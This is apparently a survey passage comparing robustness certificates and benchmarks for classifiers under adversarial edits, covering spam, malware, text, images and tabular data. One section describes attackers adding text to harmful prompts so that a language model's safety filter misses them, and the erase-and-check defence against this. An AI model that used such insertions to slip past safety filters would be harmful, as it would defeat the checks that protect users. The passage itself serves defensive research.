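*Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann, 2020) presents a certificate with two noise settings, the probability of deleting a feature that is present and the probability of adding one that is absent. It certifies separate numbers of additions and deletions. The certificate was tested mainly on graph neural networks, which classify linked items from each item's own features and those of its neighbours. One dataset had 2,810 scientific papers linked by citations, with 2,879 binary features for the words in their abstracts. The attacker could change words in any of the papers to get one of them misclassified. The table gives the largest certified number of changes, averaged over the papers.

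| Chance of deleting a present word | Chance of adding an absent word | Certified deletions | Certified additions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 10% | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| 60% | 1% | 9.99 | 3.38 |
| 80% | 1% | 12.65 | 4.94 |
| 80% | 0% | 18.66 | 2.14 |

Noise that is equally likely to add an absent word or delete a present one gives the same radius for additions and deletions, but both radii are smaller than with noise that favours deletion. An average abstract contains about 51 of the 2,879 words, so a 10% chance of adding each absent word adds about 280 random words. With much more noise of this kind, the network would no longer classify well.

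The last two rows reverse the ranking. The network with pure deletion noise has a guarantee that is six words better against deletions but almost three words worse against additions. The two versions differ only in the noise, so they are a clear example of two classifiers that need two measures. These are guarantees, though, and nobody attacked the two versions to test whether their actual security differs in the same way.

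The ranking of network designs also depended on what the attacker could change. Of three designs, GAT had the best guarantees against changes to the words, and APPNP had the best against changes to the citation links. Added links were the hardest to certify against. Most papers have few links, so an attacker can change a paper's classification by adding only a few links to papers of another class.

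Bojchevski and colleagues also point out that a deletion radius can help against an attacker who adds. An input may already contain the attacker's additions, and deleting them would restore the original. If a filter passes an email as legitimate with a certificate for 17 deletions, it would also have passed the email with any 17 or fewer of its words removed, so the spammer did not get it through by adding that few words. The spam email in the example can't obtain such a certificate with five additions, because at least 32% of its copies would still be labeled spam and a certificate for 17 deletions requires a nearly unanimous vote. The certificate does not stop the email, but the designer can use it to identify which verdicts of "legitimate" to distrust.

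### One radius for all edits

Inserting one element in a file or text shifts everything after it, so comparing the two versions position by position makes them look very different. The Levenshtein distance, a form of edit distance, avoids this by counting the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into the other. It is the most natural candidate for a general measure because it measures all three kinds of change on one scale.

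Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, showed that random deletion alone is enough to certify all three. Suppose the noise deletes each byte of a program with probability *p*, and a share *μ* of the copies gets the label malicious. An attacker then substitutes *r* bytes. The noise deletes all *r* original bytes from a share *p*^*r* of the original's copies, and all *r* replacements from the same share of the altered program's copies. What remains comes from the bytes that the two programs have in common, so those copies are distributed identically. In the worst case, every copy outside this share had a correct vote that the attacker can turn, and the altered program keeps a share of at least *μ* − 1 + *p*^*r*. It stays above one half as long as

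*p*^*r* > 1.5 − *μ*

A substitution has the same effect as a deletion and an insertion but counts as one edit. Substitutions are therefore the worst case among all mixes of *r* edits, so the radius for substitutions covers every mix.

The group applied the method to MalConv, a neural network that reads raw bytes, on two datasets of Windows programs. The table shows the results for the smaller dataset, which has about 13,900 test programs.

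| Chance of deleting each byte | Accuracy without attack | Median certified radius |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No smoothing | 98.9% | None |
| 90% | 97.1% | 6 bytes |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 bytes |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 bytes |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 bytes |

The network can do without 99.5% of the bytes in each vote because the 1,000 votes, each on a different random remnant, together cover nearly the whole program. At this setting, certified accuracy was 91% at a radius of 128 bytes, meaning that for 91% of the test programs, the detector's verdict was correct and guaranteed not to change under up to 128 edits. By comparison, fewer than 128 bytes triggered 83% of the matches from a set of YARA rules, which security firms use to find telltale patterns in files.

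Smoothing raised the share of malware missed from 1.8% to 6.8% when the group tuned every detector to wrongly flag 0.5% of harmless programs. Performance dropped more on the larger set, where accuracy fell from 98.9% to 86.9% for a median radius of only 68 bytes.

Huang and colleagues also compared random deletion with random masking, an earlier method that hides bytes without removing them and certifies only substitutions. When the two methods deleted or hid the same share of bytes, random deletion had higher certified accuracy at every radius. A guarantee against three kinds of edit therefore did not have to be smaller than a guarantee against one. This is the best support that certificates give to a general measure.

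### What the edit radius hides

If the detector with 99.5% deletion labels all 4,000 sampled copies of a program malicious, the separate formulas in *RS-Del* guarantee that the verdict won't change after up to 138 insertions or about 1,300 deletions. The formula for arbitrary edits guarantees this for up to 137 edits, which is close to the insertion limit but doesn't show that the program can undergo over nine times as many deletions.

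For malware, the guarantee is weaker against insertions, which are the easier change to make. The group measured how much five published attacks changed the files. Two attacks on the file header changed a median of 17 and 58 bytes, few enough for the certificate to cover. But these attacks evaded the ordinary network on at most 1% of programs, so a certificate was hardly needed against them. The displacement attack changed 17 KB, an attack that fills unused space changed 35 KB, and GAMMA, which appends sections copied from harmless programs, changed 2.1 MB. Certifying 2.1 million insertions by majority vote would require noise that keeps about one byte in three million, which would leave most copies empty.

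Smoothing also did not consistently help against attacks beyond the certified radius. With 97% deletion, GAMMA's success rate fell from 99% to 54% on the smaller set of programs but rose from 76% to 100% on the larger one. The group suspects that so much harmless content outweighs the signs that a program is malicious, as extra legitimate words do in spam. When the attacker knew the network, smoothing did lower the displacement attack's success rate on both sets, from 74% to 57% and from 94% to 75%.

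The edit radius can also undervalue a detector that is strong against only one kind of change. The monotone PDF classifier withstood unlimited insertions on almost every malicious file but seldom withstood deletions. An edit radius depends on the smallest change of any kind that could evade the detector, so it would reflect mainly the weakness against deletions. A ranking that put this classifier below one with a radius of 137 bytes would mislead a designer whose opponent only appends content.

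One remedy in *RS-Del* is to let the detector flag a program even when fewer than half of its copies look malicious. An attacker must then reduce the share of malicious votes further to escape detection. Lowering the threshold from 50% to 5% raised the median radius from 137 to 578 bytes for malicious programs and reduced it from 137 to 10 bytes for harmless ones. Readjusting the underlying network kept false positives at 0.5% and missed malware at about 7%. This trade-off is suitable when attackers have no reason to disguise harmless programs, but 578 bytes is still far too little against GAMMA.

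The meaning of a radius also depends on what counts as one edit. The group repeated the experiment with whole machine instructions, so that inserting a six-byte instruction counted as one edit instead of six. The median radius with 99.5% deletion was again 137. The two radii have to be similar because the formula contains only the deletion probability and the share of votes, but 137 instructions take up many more than 137 bytes. Two detectors with the same radius can therefore offer quite different protection.

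### Certificates by word operation

For text, the strongest attempt to treat each kind of change separately is *Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023). It certifies four operations on words and uses a different noise for each. To protect against synonym swaps, it replaces words with random synonyms, with close ones more likely, and to protect against reordering, it shuffles the text randomly. For insertions it shuffles the text and adds random numbers to the vectors that represent its words, and for deletions it shuffles the text and blanks out random words.

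The four radii have different units. Synonym swaps are measured by how far down a list of similar words the replacement is, reordering by the total distance that words move, insertions by the distance between word vectors, and deletions by the number of words deleted. The radii therefore can't be used to tell whether a classifier is safer against insertions than against deletions.

They do allow comparisons between classifiers for each operation. The group tested BERT (a pre-trained language model) and an LSTM (a smaller network) on news, product reviews and film reviews, with three levels of noise. In all 36 combinations of dataset, noise level and operation, BERT's certified accuracy was at least as high as the LSTM's. On film reviews with low noise, for example, it was 89.6% against 84.0% for synonym swaps and 90.8% against 82.2% for insertions. A general measure would have ranked these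 two correctly. But this is an easy case, because BERT was also more accurate without any attack and these figures count every certified text, however small its radius.

Zhang, Hong and colleagues argue that their insertion certificate is universal, because all four operations amount to moving words and changing their vectors. This is mathematically true, but the certificate can guarantee nothing about word edits. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024), by the group behind RS-Del, calculates how much movement the certificate must cover. If an attacker deletes the first word of a 50-word text, the other 49 words each move up one place and the blank moves 49 places to the end, a total of 98, but the certificate covers at most 50 for a text of that length. The group found that, for texts of more than two words, the *Text-CRS* certificates for insertion and deletion do not guarantee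 resistance to even one arbitrary edit.

### Edit distance for spam and news

*CERT-ED* extends random deletion to text with any number of classes and counts edits in words. The experiments compare it with RanMASK, a certificate that hides random words and covers only substitutions. Both methods used RoBERTa, another pre-trained language model. The table shows the results on spam and legitimate emails averaging 228 words.

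| Method | Changes covered | Share of words removed or hidden | Accuracy without attack | Median certified radius |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No smoothing | None | 0% | 98.0% | None |
| RanMASK | Substitutions | 90% | 97.7% | 6 words |
| CERT-ED | All edits | 90% | 97.8% | 6 words |
| RanMASK | Substitutions | 95% | 96.1% | 11 words |
| CERT-ED | All edits | 95% | 97.8% | 10 words |

Again, the more general certificate has almost as large a radius. Huang and colleagues also counted how many different texts each certificate covers, which puts certificates for different operations on one scale. At 90%, CERT-ED's median certificate on the emails covers about 15 times as many texts as RanMASK's. But the count gives every text equal weight, and most of the covered texts are strings of random words that no spammer would send, so a larger count does not imply a harder task for the spammer.

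The certificates also did not predict which filter would do better under attack. The group ran five attacks on 1,000 emails. The CERT-ED filter did better by 1.2 to 2.2 percentage points against the three that only replace words or alter characters. RanMASK did slightly better, by 0.2 and 1.1 points, against the two that can also insert words, although its certificate does not cover insertions. The gap was larger on short news items, where 77.3% of RanMASK's verdicts stayed correct under one of the inserting attacks, against 67.9% of CERT-ED's. The comparison was not quite even, because each attack had ten minutes per text and CERT-ED answers about three times as fast. As a result, that inserting attack made about 8,900 attempts per news item against CERT-ED and 4,300 against RanMASK.

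A large radius is not always desirable for text. If someone replaces "good" with "bad" in a one-line film review, the correct label changes, but a classifier certified against one substitution must give both versions the same label, so it gets one wrong. CERT-ED's median radius on film reviews was only 2 words, and accuracy fell from 93.5% to 88.3%, possibly because sentiment can depend on single words, according to the paper. A spam email stays spam after many edits, so a radius that is too large for film reviews may suit spam detection.

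*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) defines the guarantee in character edits instead of word edits. Replacing "cheap" with "che@p" is one edit in either unit, but replacing it with "inexpensive" is one word edit and nine character edits. A guarantee measured in characters is therefore more useful against a spammer who misspells words than against one who uses synonyms.

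### Certificates for additions to harmful prompts

Some certificates deliberately cover one kind of manipulation instead of using a general measure. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) concerns attackers who add text to a harmful request so that a language model's safety filter no longer detects it. The method, erase-and-check, removes different words from the prompt and runs the filter on each shortened version. If the attacker added no more text than the method erases, one of these versions is the original request, so the method flags the prompt whenever the filter detects that request on its own.

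The number of versions to check depends on where the attacker may add words. For a prompt of 100 words with up to five added, there are 5 shortened versions if the additions can only be at the end, 490 if they form one block at an unknown place, and more than 79 million if they can be scattered anywhere. The paper treats three types of attacker of differing strength separately, and identifies running time as the method's main limitation. It also reports that accuracy on safe prompts falls as the erased length grows, because the filter can raise a false alarm on each extra version. A designer who knows that attackers only append text can therefore have a guarantee that needs less computation and brings fewer false alarms than one who must prepare for additions anywhere. Neither guarantee covers an attacker who deletes or rewords part of the request.

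## Benchmarks: combining many attacks into one score

A designer who has separate results for additions, deletions and edits still has to pick one classifier. To settle the choice, benchmarks use a fixed rule to combine the results for a list of attacks into one score. The common rules can rank the same two classifiers differently, and in the published benchmarks the order of the best classifiers often depends on which attacks are included.

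### Four rules and one example

Suppose spam filter X catches 80% of spam when spammers add words and 30% when they delete words, both within a stated budget. Filter Y catches 50% in either case. For the last row of the table, suppose the best known defences catch 80% when spammers add words and 50% when they delete them.

| Score | Filter X | Filter Y | What the designer must know |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
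| Average of the two attacks | 55% | 50% | How often each attack occurs |
| Worst single attack | 30% | 50% | Which attacks are possible |
| Union accuracy | 10% to 30% | 0% to 50% | Which attacks are possible, and the outcome for each email |
| Average relative to the best known defence | 80% | 81% | How often each attack occurs, and the best result against it so far |

The average is the detection rate when half the spammers add words and half delete them, but a designer who doesn't know the mix has no reason to weight the two equally. X does better than Y whenever more than 40% of spammers add words. The choice of attacks also affects the weights. If a benchmark includes three similar deletion attacks and one addition attack, X's average drops to 42.5% and Y's stays at 50%.

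A classifier's score against its worst single attack is the right measure when a spammer has found out which kind of change works best against a filter and uses it on every email. The score doesn't depend on how common each attack is, and adding another attack to the list can only lower it or leave it unchanged. But if one attack on the list defeats every classifier, all of them score close to zero and the ranking becomes meaningless.

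Union accuracy assumes that the spammer picks the better kind of change for each email. Nobody can calculate it from the figures 80% and 30%. Of 100 spam emails, X catches 80 under additions and 30 under deletions. If those 30 are all among the 80, X withstands both attacks on 30 emails. If the overlap is as small as possible, the 20 emails that additions disguise are all among the 30, which leaves 10. In general, for *n* attacks:

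(sum of the separate accuracies) − (*n* − 1) × 100% ≤ union accuracy ≤ lowest separate accuracy

The lower limit is zero if the left-hand side is negative. The same reasoning gives a range of 0% to 50% for Y, so either filter could be better. The range is even less informative when there are many attacks. A classifier with 80% accuracy against each of eight attacks could have a union accuracy anywhere from 0% to 80%.

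The relative score corrects for some attacks being harder to resist than others. An accuracy of 30% may be poor against one attack and close to the best anyone has achieved against another. But the ranking also depends on other people's classifiers. In the table, Y is slightly ahead. If someone builds a filter that catches 90% under deletions, X's score becomes 67% and Y's 59%, so X takes the lead although neither filter has changed.

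### Separate leaderboards for separate attackers

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of image classifiers, uses separate leaderboards instead of one combined score. One covers attacks limited in the largest change to any pixel value, another covers attacks limited in Euclidean distance, and a third covers ordinary image corruptions that no attacker chooses. By 2021 the leaderboards had more than 120 evaluations. On small colour photographs, the first kind of attack may change every pixel value by up to 8/255, about 3% of the full range.

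Within each attack leaderboard, the benchmark runs four attack programs in turn, each only on the images that the classifier still gets right after the earlier ones. It then reports union accuracy, the share of images still classified correctly after all four. The programs all simulate the same attacker, with the same permitted changes and budget, so taking the union gives a better estimate of the worst that attacker can do. Averaging the results would make a classifier look safer whenever someone added a weak program to the list, and Croce and colleagues repeat the criticism that an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC, received for averaging.

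For corruptions, Croce and colleagues average over types and severities because nobody is selecting the most harmful corruption. Similarly, an average suits a mixed population of spammers who don't adapt to the filter, while union accuracy suits a spammer who does.

Running each attack only on the inputs where all earlier attacks failed saves computing time, but it doesn't measure how well each later attack works on the full set of inputs. A benchmark has to run every attack on every input to report both the combined score and a separate score for each attack.

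RobustBench also excludes classifiers that have random components, have outputs that are flat almost everywhere, or solve an optimisation problem for each input, because standard attacks often fail against these even when the classifiers are no safer. The rule excludes tricks like Goodfellow's staircase, but also randomised smoothing, so the leaderboards cannot compare smoothed classifiers with the rest.

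### Attacks that the classifier has not seen

Croce and colleagues want each leaderboard to test classifiers on the kind of attack they were trained against, and they list testing on other kinds among DEEPSEC's reported shortcomings. ImageNet-UA instead tests classifiers only on attacks that were not used in training, because real attackers invent new ones.

In the first version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained 48 image classifiers against eight attacks. To score a classifier, they divided its accuracy against each of six attacks, over six budgets, by the best accuracy that training against that attack had achieved, then averaged the six ratios.

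For classifiers trained against the largest-change attack, small increases in the training budget at first raised both the score for that attack and the average for the six others. A fourfold increase in the budget then raised the score for the largest-change attack from 72.1 to 89.1 but lowered the average for the others from 42.3 to 37.5. A designer who looked only at the usual largest-change attack would have picked the classifier that did worse on the others.

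The 2023 version of the paper, by Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, has 19 attacks, 18 of them new, and uses eight of them for the score. It drops the comparison with the best defence and takes a plain average of the eight accuracies. The table shows five of the ten classifiers in the paper's main comparison, under four of the eight attacks. The JPEG attack alters the numbers that the JPEG format uses to store an image, the snow attack adjusts the brightness of added snowflakes, the elastic attack warps the image, and the kaleidoscope attack lays coloured polygons over it.

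| Classifier | No attack | JPEG | Snow | Elastic | Kaleidoscope | Average of all eight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DINOv2 (large) | 86.1% | 14.3% | 14.2% | 42.6% | 46.2% | 27.7% |
| ViT-base, adversarially trained | 76.8% | 52.6% | 27.1% | 26.3% | 8.1% | 25.8% |
| ConvNeXt-base, adversarially trained | 76.1% | 39.0% | 30.2% | 23.8% | 2.5% | 22.3% |
| ConvNeXt-V2 (large) | 87.3% | 0.0% | 4.0% | 39.1% | 16.1% | 19.2% |
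| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 4.4% | 0.0% | 1.6% |

The ordinary ResNet-50, an older network, ranks last or ties for last against all eight attacks, much as the tree ensembles in Kantchelian and colleagues' experiment were the weakest under every distance. First place changes with the attack, and five classifiers each rank first against at least one.

Across all ten classifiers, the elastic and kaleidoscope attacks give almost identical rankings, with a Spearman coefficient of 0.94, and the JPEG and snow attacks give similar ones, at 0.82. The coefficient between JPEG and kaleidoscope is −0.02, so a classifier's rank under one does not help predict its rank under the other. Adversarial training against small pixel changes seems to help more against JPEG and snow than against elastic and kaleidoscope. The selection of these ten classifiers favours those with the best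 trade-offs, which tends to weaken correlations, so agreement across classifiers in general may well be higher.

A single attack can also determine which model has the highest average. Without the kaleidoscope attack, which adds coloured polygons to images, DINOv2 drops from first place to third (25.1%), behind the adversarially trained ViT (28.3%) and the adversarially trained ConvNeXt (25.2%).

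That lead may also be partly due to weak attacks. Against an ordinary largest-change attack with a budget of 4/255, DINOv2 kept 15.3% accuracy. When Kaufmann and colleagues switched to two of the stronger programs that RobustBench uses, its accuracy fell to zero, while that of a ResNet-50 trained against such attacks fell only from 38.9% to 33.8%. The eight scored attacks use the same basic search as the first, weaker program, so DINOv2's scores against them may also be too high.

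Kaufmann and colleagues also checked that their budgets were reasonable by asking people to label the attacked images. People labelled 91.2% of them correctly, compared with 95.4% of the originals, but only 80.2% for the attack that imitates a screen glitch. Each kind of data needs its own version of this check, such as a sandbox test for malware.

### Average and worst case on 180 attacks

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) compared the rules directly. It tested 16 classifiers of small colour photographs against 180 attacks, made up of nine types at 20 strengths each. The types include changes limited under three norms, shifts in colour, small movements of pixels, warping and changes to compressed images. None of the classifiers had trained on all of them, so every result includes at least some attacks that were new to the classifier.

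The benchmark's main score is the competitiveness ratio, which is a classifier's accuracy under an attack as a percentage of the accuracy of a small network trained on exactly that attack. One leaderboard ranks classifiers by the average of their 180 ratios and the other by their lowest ratio. Because the reference network is small, a larger classifier can score above 100%.

The best average was 67.76 and the best worst-case score was 3.30. Guessing among the ten classes of photographs gives an accuracy of 10%, so every classifier did worse than guessing against at least one attack. The three classifiers with the best worst-case scores ranked fourth, fifth and sixth on average. This disagreement matters less than the rankings suggest, because the three worst-case scores were 3.30, 3.04 and 2.47, and these differences are too small to be a reason for deploying one classifier over another.

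The choice of rule matters more when deciding how to train. Dai and colleagues also trained networks against one kind of attack and tracked both scores. With more rounds of training, the average generally rose and the worst case fell, because the networks became less resistant to warping but more resistant to the other attacks. A designer who tunes by the average would therefore train for longer than one who tunes by the worst case. Extra synthetic training images raised the average to 69.14, higher than that of any classifier on the leaderboard, and left the worst case about the same.

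A second score, the stability constant, measures how abruptly a classifier's accuracy changes between attacks of similar difficulty. The benchmark defines an attack's difficulty as the error rate of the small network trained on it. It compares each attack used to train the classifier with all attacks within three percentage points of it in difficulty, and reports the largest change in accuracy per unit of difference in difficulty. A low constant is good because attackers rarely use only the exact changes that the designer trained on.

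This score is hard to use in practice. Among the six classifiers in the two top-three lists, it ranges from 1.75 to 5,823, presumably because two attacks can be almost equally difficult, and dividing by the tiny difference gives a huge result. The lowest value belongs to a classifier trained on no attacks, so unaltered images were apparently the only starting point for the comparison.

### Data with rules that an attack must obey

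The pixels in an image can take almost any values, but the features of network traffic or a web address depend on each other. For example, a host name cannot be longer than the address that contains it. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) is a benchmark built around such rules. It tests more than 200 neural networks on five datasets: botnet traffic, loan applications, malware, phishing addresses and survival in intensive care. It uses one attack, which combines a gradient search with a genetic algorithm and respects the rules, and compares it with a version that ignores them.

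The table gives the correlation, across networks, between accuracy under the attack that ignores the rules and accuracy under the attack that follows them. The values marked "about 1" follow from the published significance levels. The table omits the malware data for a reason given below.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Botnet traffic | 0.22 | about 1 |
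| Loan applications | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| Phishing addresses | 0.46 | about 1 |
| Intensive care | 0.62 | 0.91 |

For networks with ordinary training, accuracy under the attack that ignores the rules is a poor guide to accuracy under the realistic attack, which follows them. On the loan data, an RLN network had an accuracy of 68.3% without an attack, 68.3% under the attack that ignores the rules, and 0% under the one that follows them. An STG network had 66.4%, 66.4% and 53.6%. RLN therefore ranks above STG under the simpler attack but far below it under the realistic one.

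The attacker who ignores the rules does less damage because the benchmark counts an attack as failed if its result breaks a rule. This attacker wastes effort on inputs that the system would reject. A larger set of permitted changes never makes evasion harder, but ignoring the rules doesn't enlarge that set.

The agreement after adversarial training favours a general measure, though part of it may be an artefact. The benchmark attacks only inputs of the critical class, such as malicious connections, so its robust accuracy is a detection rate that does not count false alarms. Some of the trained networks flagged nearly everything or nearly nothing. Such a network scores about the same under any attack, which raises the correlation.

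The same gap can distort the ranking. In mid-2024, the top STG network on the botnet leaderboard caught 98.3% of malicious connections under attack, but only 1.3% of its alarms were correct. Another STG network a few places lower caught 95.3%, with 98.2% of its alarms correct. Most designers would prefer the second. Measuring the detection rate at 1% false positives, as many of the spam and malware studies do, would have ruled out the first.

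On the malware data, the networks kept accuracies of 92% to 99% under attack, even with ordinary training. Simonetto and colleagues call them completely robust and leave them out of the later comparisons. The data have 24,222 features, most of which appear in each rule, so the attack probably had trouble finding any valid change within its small Euclidean budget. Attackers who append megabytes of harmless content to a program are not limited by that budget, so these accuracies don't measure robustness against them.

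The size of the budget can also reverse a ranking. A TabNet network for detecting phishing addresses had a robust accuracy of 91.8% after adversarial training alone, while the best version that also used synthetic training data had 89.9%. With ten times the budget, the first fell to 0% and the second stayed above 40%.

### One distance for many manipulations

A researcher can look for one distance under which all the attacks count as small changes, instead of combining a score for each. Edit distance does this for insertions, deletions and substitutions. For images, the obvious candidate is how different two pictures look to a person. A slight warp, a colour shift and faint noise change pixel values in very different ways, but each leaves the picture looking much the same.

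Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) point out in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* that this true perceptual distance is hard to compute. They instead use LPIPS, which compares a neural network's internal responses to the two images, and train classifiers against any change within a given LPIPS distance.

Classifiers trained this way rank first and second on Dai and colleagues' worst-case leaderboard, which fits the idea that the training protects broadly. But their scores are the 3.30 and 3.04 mentioned above, so some attacks still defeat both almost completely. On a 100-class version of ImageNet-UA, the perceptually trained network had an average accuracy of 26.2% under the eight attacks, compared with 25.0% for the best network trained against a single norm. (The 25.0% comes from Kaufmann and colleagues' results table; their text gives 22.6%.) Adding a penalty on variation in the perceptually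 trained network's high-level features raised its average accuracy to 29.5%.

Perceptual distance assumes that the attacker has to keep a human viewer from noticing anything, or at least keep the picture recognisable. This is partly true of spam, since a person must still be able to read it, and "che@p" does look like "cheap". But a spammer can also reword a sales message completely, so that it looks very different, and still sell the same product. The assumption fails for malware, because nobody looks at a program's bytes. Perceptual distance therefore works across image manipulations but doesn't extend to other kinds of data.

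There is no agreed distance for data in tables. Simonetto and colleagues note that researchers have proposed several measures of how noticeable a change is, but have not tested them against human judgment or against each other. Their benchmark uses Euclidean distance because it is well established, but lets users substitute their own measure.

### Scores in money or effort

Money can also serve as a common scale for any kind of manipulation. The score would be the share of malicious inputs for which the cheapest successful evasion costs the attacker more than it earns. In 2022, Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso proposed accounting for the attacker's costs and gains for tabular data. Similarly, Li and Vorobeychik's spammer gives up when evasion costs too much.

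Knowing how much effort each attack takes would settle the choice between the combination rules for filters X and Y. If only additions are worth the effort to the spammer, only accuracy under additions matters, and X wins by 80% to 50%. If only deletions are, Y wins by 50% to 30%. If both are, the spammer uses whichever works on each email, and the score is the union accuracy. The designer would not have to guess how often each attack occurs.

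It is hard to find a price for each manipulation. Chen, Liao and colleagues used forum offers to price Twitter accounts with short names, but deleting a system call has no market price. Many costs are also fixed. An evasion tool that costs $10,000 to write adds a tenth of a cent to each email in a campaign of ten million, but $10 to each in a campaign of a thousand. The same filter would therefore be safe from the small spammer but not from the large one.

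Prices also change, so an Android detector's score in money would have to fall when a tool like *DroidBreaker* made permissions easy to hide, even though the detector stayed the same. The formula is the same for every application, but each score is valid only for one kind of attacker at one time.

### What the attacker can do, as part of the figure

NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) provides terms for describing the attacker a benchmark simulates. It sorts attacks by the learning method, the stage at which the attack takes place, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It is a taxonomy, not a standard for reporting results, so it doesn't specify how to combine attack results into one score or how many attacks to run.

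Its categories still work as a checklist for any robustness figure. RobustBench's first leaderboard fills in all of them: the attacker wants any wrong label, knows everything about the classifier, and can change every pixel by up to 8/255. "Filter X is 80% robust" fills in none. A usable version would be that X catches 80% of spam at a 1% false positive rate, against a spammer who knows the weights and may add up to 20 dictionary words but delete none. Anyone whose opponent can also delete words would know that the figure doesn't apply.

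Apostol Vassilev, who co-wrote the taxonomy, says in slides for a NIST presentation that no AI system can have maximum accuracy and maximum robustness to attack at once, so organisations have to accept trade-offs and set priorities for each system and use. They also have to make trade-offs between robustness to different attacks. An average with equal weights still sets priorities, and a designer who adopts a benchmark's score adopts the weights of the people who drew up its list of attacks.
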